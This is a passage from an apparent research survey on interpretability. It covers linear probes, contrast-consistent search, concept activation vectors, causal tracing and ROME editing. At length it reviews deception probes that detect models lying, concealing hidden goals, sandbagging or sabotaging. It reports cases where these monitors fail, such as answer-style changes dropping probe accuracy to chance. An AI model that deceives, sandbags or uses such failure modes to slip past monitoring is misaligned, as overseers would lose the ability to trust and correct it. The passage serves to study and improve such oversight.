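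The refitted probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, while the frozen probe's ranged from 0.875 to 1.000. On their own, the refitted probes' scores would suggest that some wordings reversed the representation of truth. For one wording, both probes classified held-out ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Both used the same activations, so the difference must come from the probes.

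The model's behaviour did not explain the refitted scores either. Under two of the wordings, the model lied to rivals about equally often (on 80.3% and 80.5% of trials), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080.

### Searching for truth without labels

One way to avoid ambiguous labels is to use no labels at all. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed a method that does this, called contrast-consistent search (CCS). They also wanted to avoid labels because people can't supply correct ones for questions they can't answer.

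CCS turns each yes-no question into a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both texts, and the researcher saves an activation from each. Subtracting the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" example, and likewise for "No", is meant to remove the difference due to the final word. A linear probe p then turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Training minimises the average of this quantity over all pairs:

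L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

Here x⁺ is the "Yes" text and x⁻ is the "No" text. The first term penalises probabilities that do not add up to 1, since exactly one of the two texts should be true. The second penalises uncertain predictions. If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. Giving 0.5 to both texts makes the first term 0 and the second 0.25, while giving 1 to one text and 0 to the other makes both terms 0.

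The loss does not specify which end of the probe's scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways and kept the higher accuracy, so 50% was the lowest possible result. They reported an average accuracy of 71.2% across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for the models' own calibrated answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They also put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt to mislead the models. This had little effect on most of them, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The accuracy of CCS on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, which suggested that CCS could recover correct answers that the model encoded but did not output.

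The argument for CCS was that few features other than truth would be consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions will do. Let h be 1 if a question mentions an animal and 0 if it does not, and consider a probe with:

p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h

The two values always add up to 1, and one of them is always 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect CCS score while answering "yes" to every question that mentions an animal. A second theorem, for a slightly corrected form of the loss, shows that for any CCS probe and any other way of sorting the questions, there is a probe that sorts them that way with exactly the same loss.

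The theorems show that such probes exist, but they might not be linear, and training might not find them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what CCS finds in practice. They had Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, judge whether film reviews were positive or negative, and added the word "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each text. CCS probes trained on this data from different random starting points now identified the reviews' sentiment no better than chance, and many of them identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

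The researchers then replaced the random words with the opinion of a character called Alice. The probes predicted what Alice thought of the film, and the review had little effect on their output. In a subtler test, the prompt explained through examples that Alice gives wrong answers about companies because she dislikes capitalism, but it didn't include her opinion of the text in question. Almost half the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer for texts about companies, while performing well on other topics.

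What these probes measured is also open to dispute. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe in the explicit-opinion test might be detecting whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the text, rather than representing her view. Both descriptions fit the data equally well, which is the same problem as in Jayabahu's game.

The researchers also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the direction along which data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods agreed more often than their accuracies alone would explain, so the consistency loss probably contributed little. Their results seem to come mostly from the contrast pairs, with both methods picking up whatever differs most prominently between the two texts, which is sometimes the truth. Probes trained with labels did well throughout these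 experiments because the researchers had added the distractions at random, so a probe that tracked them would not have matched the labels.

Later work tried to fix the step in CCS that subtracts averages. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) points out that this step removes only the most prominent difference between the texts, and that the next most prominent difference may not be knowledge.

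### Negated statements

Probes trained with labels have trouble of their own when the labels agree with something simpler than truth. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt a probe that other researchers had trained on simple true and false statements about subjects such as animals, cities and companies. Nearly all the statements were affirmative. Levinstein and Herrmann trained it on LLaMA 30B, a model from Meta, and tested it on subjects missing from its training data. They then tested it on negations, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". These are its accuracies at the last layer:

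| Test statements | Affirmative (%) | Negated (%) | Negated, after adding other negations to the training data (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 82.6 | 40.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | 72.2 | 55.5 | 56.7 |

The probe was accurate on affirmative statements, even about new subjects, which had looked like evidence of a general representation of truth. But it did worse than chance on negated scientific facts. Adding negated statements about companies and the affirmative versions of the scientific facts to its training data raised its accuracy on the negated facts only slightly above chance.

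Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) offer an explanation in *Truth is Universal*. They found two directions that separate true from false statements. One points from false to true for all statements, while the other does so for affirmative statements but reverses for negated ones. The two agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those can learn a mixture of them. Bürger and colleagues isolated the general direction by training on both types of statement. Levinstein and Herrmann's result was less encouraging, but they had added only 550 negated statements to about 16,000 affirmative ones, so a probe that got every negation wrong would still have fitted about 97% of its training data.

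Levinstein and Herrmann also tried CCS on pairs made of a statement and its negation. Its loss was very low, but its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%. At one layer the probe had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative statements an average probability of 0.990 and negated ones 0.012, although about half of each were true. Subtracting each group's average should have prevented this, but it may have failed because the reported probes were nonlinear. After the subtraction, a linear probe gives both groups the same average score before that score is converted to a probability, whereas a nonlinear probe can still separate them.

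They doubt that better consistency conditions would solve the problem. Take the property "true and commonly believed". For any statement x and any property P of it, the laws of probability guarantee that:

Pr(x and P) + Pr(not x, or not P) = 1

A probe for "true and commonly believed" is therefore as coherent as a probe for truth. Requiring probes to satisfy more rules of probability would exclude some properties but leave many others. Farquhar and colleagues argue that language models must keep track of what many people and groups believe to predict internet text, and that each of those sets of beliefs could be about as consistent as the truth.

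### Finding horses without seeing one

Researchers who study image classifiers face the same problem, but they can sometimes see what a probe responds to. A linear probe for a concept such as "horse" learns a direction, which they call a concept activation vector (CAV). Other methods use this vector to estimate how much the concept matters to the classifier's decisions, so a vector that mixes horses with pasture would give misleading explanations.

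In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) tested how much of a probe's accuracy can come from such mixtures. They trained probes on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, with one probe for each of 148 kinds of object. For horses, they then collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly flagged as containing a horse, and trained a second probe to separate these false positives from ordinary images without horses. They tested whether this second probe could find horses, even though none of its training images contained one. Across all 148 objects, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing.

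The two probes' directions were also similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). By comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Some of the overlap between the probes comes from the method, because the first probe selected the images used to train the second. A false positive may also share real features with the target, as a cow does with a horse. Even so, a probe can reach 74% accuracy when its training data contains no examples of its concept.

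Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three ways to measure how well a vector aligns with its concept. Hard accuracy is accuracy on images whose backgrounds have been swapped for random ones, so that pasture no longer helps. The segmentation score uses outlines of the objects and measures how much of the evidence for the concept comes from inside the outline:

S = positive evidence inside the object / positive evidence in the whole image

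The third measure, augmentation robustness, checks whether the probe's score changes when an image is flipped, for example, or loses its colour:

R = 1 − |v·Δz| / ‖Δz‖

Here v is the concept vector, scaled to length 1, and Δz is the change in the activations. R is 1 if the change is perpendicular to v and 0 if it is parallel to v. R is the least informative of the three, since almost any two directions in such a large space are nearly perpendicular. Every method tested scored above 0.9.

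Hard accuracy and segmentation distinguish the methods more clearly:

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | Hard accuracy (%) | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 82.9 | 55.1 | 0.161 |
| Difference of means | 80.4 | 53.5 | 0.143 |
| Matching the object's outline | 63.3 | 59.0 | 0.231 |
| Logistic regression, same weights at every image position | 84.8 | 57.1 | 0.186 |
| Matching the outline, same weights at every image position | 72.8 | 60.7 | 0.225 |

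The standard probe's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1% when the background no longer helped identify the object, and only about 16% of its positive evidence came from the object. Part of the drop may have occurred because objects look odd on random backgrounds, which could disturb the classifier as well as the probe. The probes trained on outlines were the most accurate on these harder images but less accurate on ordinary ones, so a researcher choosing by ordinary accuracy would have rejected them. None of the methods came close to full alignment.

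Plotting which parts of an image the evidence came from also revealed a spurious signal that nobody had planned to test for. The standard probe for buildings often responded to the upper corners of images, possibly because sky there suggests that a photo was taken outdoors. Using the same probe weights at every position greatly reduced this effect.

### Making labels disagree, or keeping the probe fixed

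The most direct remedy is to train and test on data in which the target and its competitors have different labels. Rival trials provide such data in Jayabahu's game, as do negated statements for truth and swapped backgrounds for horses, though Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used the swapped backgrounds only for testing. The training method also has to respond to the new examples. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' difference-of-means probes barely improved with more data, because a few counterexamples barely change an average, whereas logistic regression can adjust to them.

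Each new kind of example rules out only the competitors it was designed to separate. To distinguish truth from common belief, a researcher would need statements that are true but widely disbelieved, and people often dispute the labels of such statements. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that some competitors will always remain for this reason. Testing a deception probe this way requires labelled lies, which may not be available for a model that has not yet been caught lying. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that could be verified in their written reasoning, and found that activation-based detectors that had worked on prompted lies did much worse on these models. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models can reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false, so even a perfect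 truth probe would miss some deception.

If one frozen probe scores every condition, a change in its results cannot come from retraining. But the probe may have learned the wrong target, and the direction it reads may not suit a new condition. Jayabahu froze mixed-fitted probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the version with an inferred bit. On a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while probes refitted on the new version reached 1.000. A researcher using only the frozen probes would have wrongly concluded that the bit was no longer decodable. Jayabahu recommends reporting both scores. When they disagree, the researcher still needs examples on which the competing labels differ to find out what either probe is measuring.

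## Do deception probes work outside their training data?

Researchers can easily make a model lie by telling it to, but they most want to catch lies that nobody asked for. A deception probe is therefore useful only if it works on lies unlike those in its training data. Testing this is hard because a lie, unlike a harmful request, can't always be recognised from the text alone, since it depends on what the model takes to be true.

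### Training on instructions to lie

Much of the research builds on *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), in which Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues trained a probe on Llama 3.3 70B. Each training example is a simple factual statement that follows a system prompt (instructions a model receives before a conversation starts) telling the model to pretend to be either an honest or a deceptive person. The researchers supply the statement, so its words are the same in both cases, and the probe learns to predict which of the two prompts preceded it.

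Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that the method leaves out the last five tokens so that the probe can't succeed by checking the fact. If the statement begins "The blue whale is the", the probe's input stops before the words that make it true or false, so the probe has to rely on whatever the prompt changed.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues then tested the probe on longer scenarios, including ones in which the model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on safety evaluations (sandbagging). The probe's AUROCs exceeded 0.96 on such datasets, although its training data contained nothing like them. The researchers also reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a threshold that flagged 1% of honest ones.

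When Cooney repeated the experiment, he could reproduce the 96% figure only by keeping an apparent mistake in the released code. A response's score is the average over its tokens, so the threshold should also be set from averages. The code set it from the scores of individual tokens, pooled across all the ordinary answers used for calibration. Correcting this lowered the detection rate to 73.2%. The mistake does not affect the AUROCs.

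Even a 1% false-alarm rate can be a problem when lies are rare. If a model gave a million answers and 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with these rates would catch about 730 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 honest answers. A probe can also have a high AUROC but a low detection rate when few false alarms are allowed. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use tools, reports a probe for false statements with an AUROC of 0.979. The probe caught 56.8% of deceptive transcripts at a 2% false-alarm rate, but only 18.9% at 1%. It read GLM-4.7-Flash's activations as that model processed transcripts that Gemini had written, so its score reflects signs of deception in the text, not Gemini's internal state.

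### Sixteen kinds of deception

Natarajan and colleagues applied the original training method to Gemma 2 9B and tested the probe on ten datasets. Its AUROC averaged 0.689 but ranged from 0.374 to 0.984. The probe did best on a game in which the prompt explicitly tells the model to lie, and worst on questions from the MASK benchmark, where the model is under pressure to misstate facts it knows. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. Something in the activations nearly always separated honest from deceptive responses, though it may have been a cue specific to that dataset.

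Natarajan and colleagues fitted 2,000 probes to find out which training choices affected performance. The choice of honest and deceptive prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, compared with 2.7% for the layer and 2.5% for the set of facts. They then wrote prompts for 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffs, white lies, concealment and forgery, based on a 1991 classification.

Choosing the best of these 16 probes for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the researchers chose after seeing the scores. A single probe chosen beforehand on a small validation set averaged 0.721. To test matching more fairly, they generated a new dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with about three expected by chance, and beat the original probe on 12.

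This suggests that the probes pick up differences between kinds of deception, but there may be far fewer than 16 kinds. Six of the probes, including those for evasion, forgery and white lies, gave closely correlated scores (0.84 to 0.97). Many probes also did well on the evasion, hoax and forgery datasets, whether or not the probe matched the dataset.

Natarajan and colleagues recommend choosing a probe for the kind of deception an organisation is worried about. In one example where the choice mattered, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company's reputation, and a customer asked whether Boeing had known about software problems with the 737 MAX. The original probe flagged a truthful answer as deceptive, while the probe for overt lies did not. They suggest the original probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie.

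### Answering like a pirate

A change of style can also defeat a probe. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3, using factual questions with instructions to answer honestly or falsely. All scored at least 0.998 on ordinary test data. Kumar then told the models to answer in eight different styles, with these AUROCs:

| Style | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
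|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pirate | 0.499 | 0.862 | 0.672 | 0.544 |
| Shakespearean | 0.657 | 0.865 | 0.643 | 0.534 |
| Childlike | 0.727 | 0.675 | 0.568 | 0.441 |
| Formal academic | 0.820 | 0.771 | 0.638 | 0.482 |
| Slang | 0.681 | 0.823 | 0.592 | 0.476 |
| Robotic | 0.618 | 0.542 | 0.579 | 0.429 |
| Poetic | 0.667 | 0.785 | 0.613 | 0.487 |
| Sarcastic | 0.547 | 0.747 | 0.566 | 0.489 |
| Mean | 0.652 | 0.759 | 0.609 | 0.485 |

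Every style reduced the probe's performance on the largest model to roughly chance. Kumar attributes this to larger models following style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe learned from neutral text.

Kumar next added pirate, formal, robotic and poetic answers to the training data and tested on the other four styles. The mean AUROC was 0.979 for the 4B model and 0.983 for the 27B model. The 27B score was up from 0.485, but most of that rise came with a change of layer. Kumar had also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe trained without the extra styles already scored 0.921 on the same four test styles. The varied training accounts for the rest of the rise, from 0.921 to 0.983.

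It is also doubtful that these probes detect lying. Between 29% and 41% of the "deceptive" examples contained a correct answer, because the model had failed to lie as instructed. The 27B model's probe scored 1.000 on successful lies and 0.998 on these correct answers. The probe was evidently detecting the instruction to lie, or perhaps an intention to follow it, rather than whether the answer was false. This ambiguity underlies perfect aliasing. Jayabahu likewise found that probes trained on instruction pairs did not consistently rank actual lies above honest answers.

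Transfer between datasets was even worse. On the 27B model, the probe trained on instructed false answers scored 0.147 on examples from MASK, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies.

### Selecting a subspace

Kumar also argued that deception does not lie along a single direction. A probe that used only the first principal component (the direction of greatest variation) scored between 0.61 and 0.80, while a probe that used five components scored above 0.90 on every model. But a linear probe on five components still combines them into one direction, so the result shows only that deception is not the main way activations vary.

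Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, used principal components to ask why probes fail to transfer. They trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B using roleplay scenarios, then tested them on sandbagging and two insider-trading datasets. Their probes had the form:

score = b + Σ βⱼzⱼ, summed over the components j in a chosen set S

zⱼ is how far the activation extends along component j, and βⱼ is the probe's weight on that component. The weights and the constant b always came from the roleplay data, and only S changed. If one component reflects a theatrical tone and another reflects a contrast between revealing and hiding information, both may help on roleplay, but only the second may help on insider trading. Leaving the first out of S makes the probe's output depend on the second instead.

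To see how well such a selection could work, Yoo and Skapars added components one at a time, each time choosing the one that most improved AUROC on labelled examples from the target dataset. They then tested the selected components on held-out target examples. They also used a method that needs no target data, in which they asked a language model to describe each component from the roleplay examples that scored highest and lowest on it and rate how well the component would generalise.

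| Probe trained on roleplay | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Components chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Components chosen from descriptions | 0.881 | 0.662 |

The other insider-trading dataset left little room for improvement, because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

The search needed only 8 to 15 components on average. The roleplay data could therefore support a probe that transferred well, but ordinary training did not find it. The components with the largest weights in the ordinary probe transferred no better than the full activations. Choosing components from their descriptions worked well for the insider-trading report but recovered only a quarter of the possible improvement on sandbagging. So far the evidence covers one model and one source of training data.

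### Instructed and spontaneous deception

All the training data so far involved instructions to deceive or roles that called for it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared this with spontaneous deception, where the prompt gives the model a reason to deceive but does not ask it to. Each scenario gave Llama 3.1 70B a fact, and a user then asked about it. In the instructed version, the prompt told the model to be honest, make something up or leave something out. In the spontaneous version, the prompt included only the incentive, and a second language model judged whether the response was deceptive.

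Probes trained on spontaneous deception scored an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. Probes trained on instructed deception scored at most 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for probes trained and tested on spontaneous deception. The gap was much larger when the task was to identify the type of deception. A probe trained on instructed examples correctly labelled 99.5% of honest answers, but only 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of omissions.

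One likely reason is that an instruction reveals the label before the model answers. In the spontaneous data, honest and deceptive answers followed the same sort of prompt, and a probe at the last token of that prompt scored only 0.604. Training on such data makes it harder for a probe to succeed by recognising the prompt. Luikham similarly suggests that the noisier labels may have kept the probe from relying on features of one setting.

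Instructed and spontaneous deception do seem to have something in common. While the model was answering, their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission, or an angle of roughly 60 degrees, compared with about 0.011 by chance. Adding the instructed direction to the activations also made the model fabricate much more in spontaneous scenarios. However, the directions that worked best for this came from the last token of the prompt, where the two were almost perpendicular, so the intervention provides little evidence about the component they share during the answer.

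### Other model families and languages

*Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) reports a far more general signal. Activations from different models have different sizes and coordinates, so a probe trained on one model cannot be applied directly to another. Nyoma replaced each activation with a list of its cosine similarities to the same model's activations on 48 fixed prompts. Probes trained on one of three small models then detected instructed lies in the others with a mean AUROC of 0.933. When the instruction also changed between a roleplay and a bluffing game, the mean was 0.821. On one of the models, a probe trained on English lies about capital cities scored 1.000 in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

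The prompts for lies were longer than those for honest answers, so Nyoma padded the honest ones to the same length with neutral filler. The scores in other languages stayed at 1.000, and transfer between two of the model families stayed between 0.87 and 0.90. But transfer from Qwen to the third family, Phi-3, fell from 0.96 to nearly zero. Nyoma suspects that Phi-3 is unusually sensitive to the filler. If so, the scores for at least one model depend heavily on the form of the prompt.

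Length is only one such cue. In the roleplay data, the lie prompts set up a fictional game, while the honest prompts just asked a question. Padding the prompts does not remove that difference, and translating them may not either. Switching to a bluffing game changes the wording, but the model is still asked to say something false.

A separate measure, which needs no honesty labels, came closer to controlling for this. Residual rank is the share of the activations' structure that their eight strongest directions miss:

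RR = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Each σ is a singular value, the strength of one direction in the matrix of activations. Every lie had a higher residual rank than the truthful answer to the same question, in 24 pairs from one model and 11 from another. Nyoma compared the bluffing game with a cooperative one in which the model helps a teammate, so both prompts now described a game, but one still asked for deception and the other for help.

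A stricter control would use cases in which the model does not follow an instruction to lie. Kumar's accidental correct answers were such cases, and the probe's output matched the instruction rather than the answer. Without a similar test, Nyoma's results could reflect a general representation of being told to lie, which would not help much in detecting lies nobody requested.

### Liars' Bench and its successors

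*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, 2025) tests detectors on 72,863 lies and honest responses that four open models wrote. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on most of the benchmark's seven datasets, probes trained on instruction pairs had a balanced accuracy near chance at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary answers. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so 50% is chance.

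In the hardest dataset, a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, even though it has been shown to know it. The benchmark's probe on Llama 3.3 70B scored an AUROC of 0.12 on this dataset. Al Zami and colleagues trained a similar probe at the model's middle layer. It scored 0.936 but flagged none of the 139 lies at the benchmark's threshold.

Even the 0.936 may depend heavily on wording. Of those 139 lies, 125 denied knowledge, while most of the honest answers did not. Checking only whether a response denied knowledge, without using activations, gave an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore looked only at responses that read exactly "I do not know the answer." On these, the same middle-layer probe scored 0.779.

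They also built a direction for knowledge. They took questions the model could answer and questions nobody could answer, such as ones about unrecorded details of real places, and wrote the same denials after both. The difference between the average activations for the two sets gave a direction that scored 0.793 on the identical responses, while the central 95% of random directions scored at most 0.733. It also beat random directions on Mistral and narrowly on Qwen, but not on Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. Even this test does not fully isolate knowledge, because the lies and the honest denials answered different questions.

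A later competition, *Aletheia's Quest* (2026), scored detectors on ten hidden datasets from models fine-tuned or prompted to lie. Al Zami and colleagues could run their detectors on eight of them. The ordinary instruction-pair probe averaged 0.784, which would have placed fifth of 30. Their main detector, which combined the knowledge direction with a direction from deceptive and honest roleplay, averaged 0.657. The winning method in the track that allowed access to activations used the suspect model's own judgement of its transcript.

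Some apparent failures on such benchmarks may come from wrong labels. Cooney examined seven families of fine-tuned models from earlier research and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. A model that has learned to give a false answer automatically is not lying, so a detector that does not flag the answer may be right.

### Three explanations for failure

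A deception probe could fail on new data because its training data was too narrow. The model may represent something common to many lies, while the probe has learned a cue specific to its training examples. Yoo and Skapars's results fit this explanation well. Or there may be several kinds of deception with little in common, as Natarajan and colleagues argue. The failure could also come from further training of the model, which can change the representation the probe reads.

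Cooney's comparison helps to separate these explanations. A probe in the style of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had a median balanced accuracy of 0.85 on ordinary prompted lies, but 0.52 on models trained to conceal a belief. The probe was also near chance when Cooney gave the original models one of the concealed beliefs, the user's gender, in a system prompt, so it evidently had trouble with this kind of lie even without the extra training.

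A second probe, trained on the model's answers to "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted version of the secret. Its median score across the trained models was 0.65, which suggests that training did lower this probe's score. Cooney had refitted both probes for each trained model, so outdated probes do not explain the drop. The prompted lies used to fit the probe may no longer have resembled the trained lies internally, or the models may not always have held the beliefs they denied.

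*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results, using probes trained on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of data. Nearly all the training lies contradicted a well-known fact or something stated earlier in the conversation, but the probes also detected lies about hidden goals, in a setting where Cooney's probes had failed. In one test, two models gave the same denial, which was true for one and false for the other. With the models' written reasoning removed, a probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false alarms. The probes also detected sabotage by AI agents slightly better than the strongest monitors that read only the agents' actions (AUROC 0.987 versus 0.977 on one benchmark).

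This is the best evidence that narrow training data explains much of the failure, but Hollinsworth and colleagues changed the probe as well as the data. Their strongest probe is a small transformer that reads six layers and many tokens, whereas Cooney's read a single layer. Performance also improved with more examples, but every training set drew equally from all 28 families, so this comparison tested the effect of quantity, not variety. When Cooney trained the single-layer probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts, its median accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

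To separate the explanations, a researcher could pick one kind of lie as the target and train three probes with the same design and number of training examples: one on a single other kind of lie, one on many other kinds, and one on the target kind. The test set would contain lies and honest answers with identical wording, from a model whose beliefs the researcher had checked separately. The researcher would then train the model further and repeat the test with both the old probes and refitted ones.

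| Result | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|
| Training on many other kinds works, but training on one does not | Narrow training data |
| Only training on the target kind works | Distinct kinds of deception |
| The old target-trained probe stops working after further training, but a refitted one works | Changed representation |

If the target-trained probe fails from the start, the labels may be wrong or the information may not be linearly decodable at that layer. The different failures of Cooney's two probes suggest that more than one explanation can apply to the same model.

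## What does causal tracing locate?

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching, so it tests what a model uses rather than what a probe can decode. Researchers developed it to find where language models store facts about the world. The prompt in the earlier example stated where the key was, but the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown" doesn't state the answer, "Seattle", so that word has to come from the model's weights.

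### Three runs

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researcher saves its activations. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors the model looks up for the subject, "Space Needle", so that they no longer identify the landmark. The third run has the same noise, but the researcher restores the saved clean activation at one layer and token position. The later layers then compute from a mixture of corrupted and clean activations.

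Suppose the model gives "Seattle" these probabilities (the numbers are only illustrative):

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 0.80 |
| Corrupted | 0.05 |
| Corrupted, with one activation restored | 0.45 |

The total effect is the probability lost to the noise, and the indirect effect is the part that the restored activation brings back:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted) = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75

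indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted) = 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40

Restoring the activation therefore recovers 0.40 / 0.75, or 53%, of the loss. Repeating the last run for every layer and position gives a map of where restoration helps most.

An activation with a large effect might only identify the landmark, leaving later layers to supply "Seattle". In addition, causal tracing measures activations, which exist only while the model is running, whereas a claim about where a fact is stored is about the weights.

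### The site in the middle layers

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single residual-stream vector recovered as much as 8.7 points, at layer 15 and the last token of the subject's name. Restoration also worked well in the final layers at the last token of the prompt, which they had expected because the model is about to produce its answer there.

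They then restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, several adjacent layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6.

Meng and colleagues then tested whether the effect of restoring a clean vector at the last subject token depended on the MLPs. They restored the vector but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values, so the MLPs could not respond to the restored information. Restoring the lowest layers now had little effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. Freezing attention in the same way did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle MLPs take in a representation of the subject and add facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

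### Editing a fact

If that is right, changing the weights of one of these MLPs should change a fact the model recalls. Meng and colleagues built an editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to test this. ROME treats as a memory the matrix W, which projects the neurons' activations back to the residual stream. The neurons' activations at the last subject token are a key, k, and the MLP's output, Wk, is the value stored under that key.

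To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME first searches for an output v that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what the model says the Space Needle is. It then changes W so that the key produces this output. A simplified version of the change is:

W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (k·k)

If a key of (1, 0) currently produces (2, 1) and the new output should be (0, 3), the edit adds the difference, (−2, 2), whenever this key occurs. A perpendicular key such as (0, 1) still produces its old output, but a key of (0.5, 1) overlaps with the edited one, so its output shifts by half the difference, (−1, 1). The full method adjusts the formula using statistics from Wikipedia text to reduce this interference.

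Meng and colleagues tested ROME by inserting 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. All but a handful of the edits made the new answer more probable than the true one, and the new answer was also more probable on 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not have affected, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% in the unedited model. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer inserted the facts just as reliably but reduced the figure for similar subjects to 40.4%.

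ROME worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and it handled reworded prompts best at layer 18. These results roughly matched the tracing map, and Meng and colleagues took the match as confirmation that the middle MLPs store facts.

### Tracing and editing, fact by fact

Both of those results are averages, and two averages can peak at similar layers even if tracing doesn't reveal where any particular fact is stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing one fact at a time. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, editing a given layer should work better for facts that tracing links strongly to that layer.

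They used GPT-J, an open model with 28 layers and 6 billion parameters, and 652 facts that it could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the share of the lost probability that tracing recovered at each layer, like the 53% above, restoring five adjacent MLP layers at a time. Many of the facts traced to layers outside the range that editing methods usually change (layers 4 to 9), such as layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at nine layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in that answer's probability it achieved. An edit that raised the probability from 0.02 to 0.99 would score 0.97 / 0.98, or about 0.99.

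The correlation between tracing effects and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual target in GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers.

Hase and colleagues also measured how much the tracing effect helps predict edit success once the edited layer is known. A statistical model using only the layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in edit success (R² = 0.947). Adding the tracing effect raised R² to 0.948.

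Perhaps inserting a new fact has little to do with where the old one is. The researchers therefore tried four other edits, including erasing the true answer and making the model more confident in it. The one closest to tracing, which they call fact forcing, trains the model to give the true answer even when the subject is noised. These are some of the results:

| Edit | Method | R² from layer | R² from layer and tracing |
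|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | ROME | 0.947 | 0.948 |
| Restore the answer given under noise | ROME | 0.294 | 0.310 |
| Erase the true answer | ROME | 0.857 | 0.858 |
| Strengthen the true answer | ROME | 0.880 | 0.880 |
| Force the true answer under noise | Fine-tuning of five layers | 0.634 | 0.666 |

Fact forcing gave the largest gain of any combination of edit and method, about 0.03. Even there, always editing an early or middle layer would have worked better than using the tracing results to choose a layer.

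Much of the 0.947 may simply reflect the failure of edits to the last layer, since ROME's average score was above 0.96 at every other layer tested. That leaves little variation for tracing to predict. Success on reworded prompts is a better test because the layer alone gave an R² of only 0.279, which left much more variation for tracing to explain. Adding tracing raised the R² only to 0.303.

### Carrying a fact and storing it

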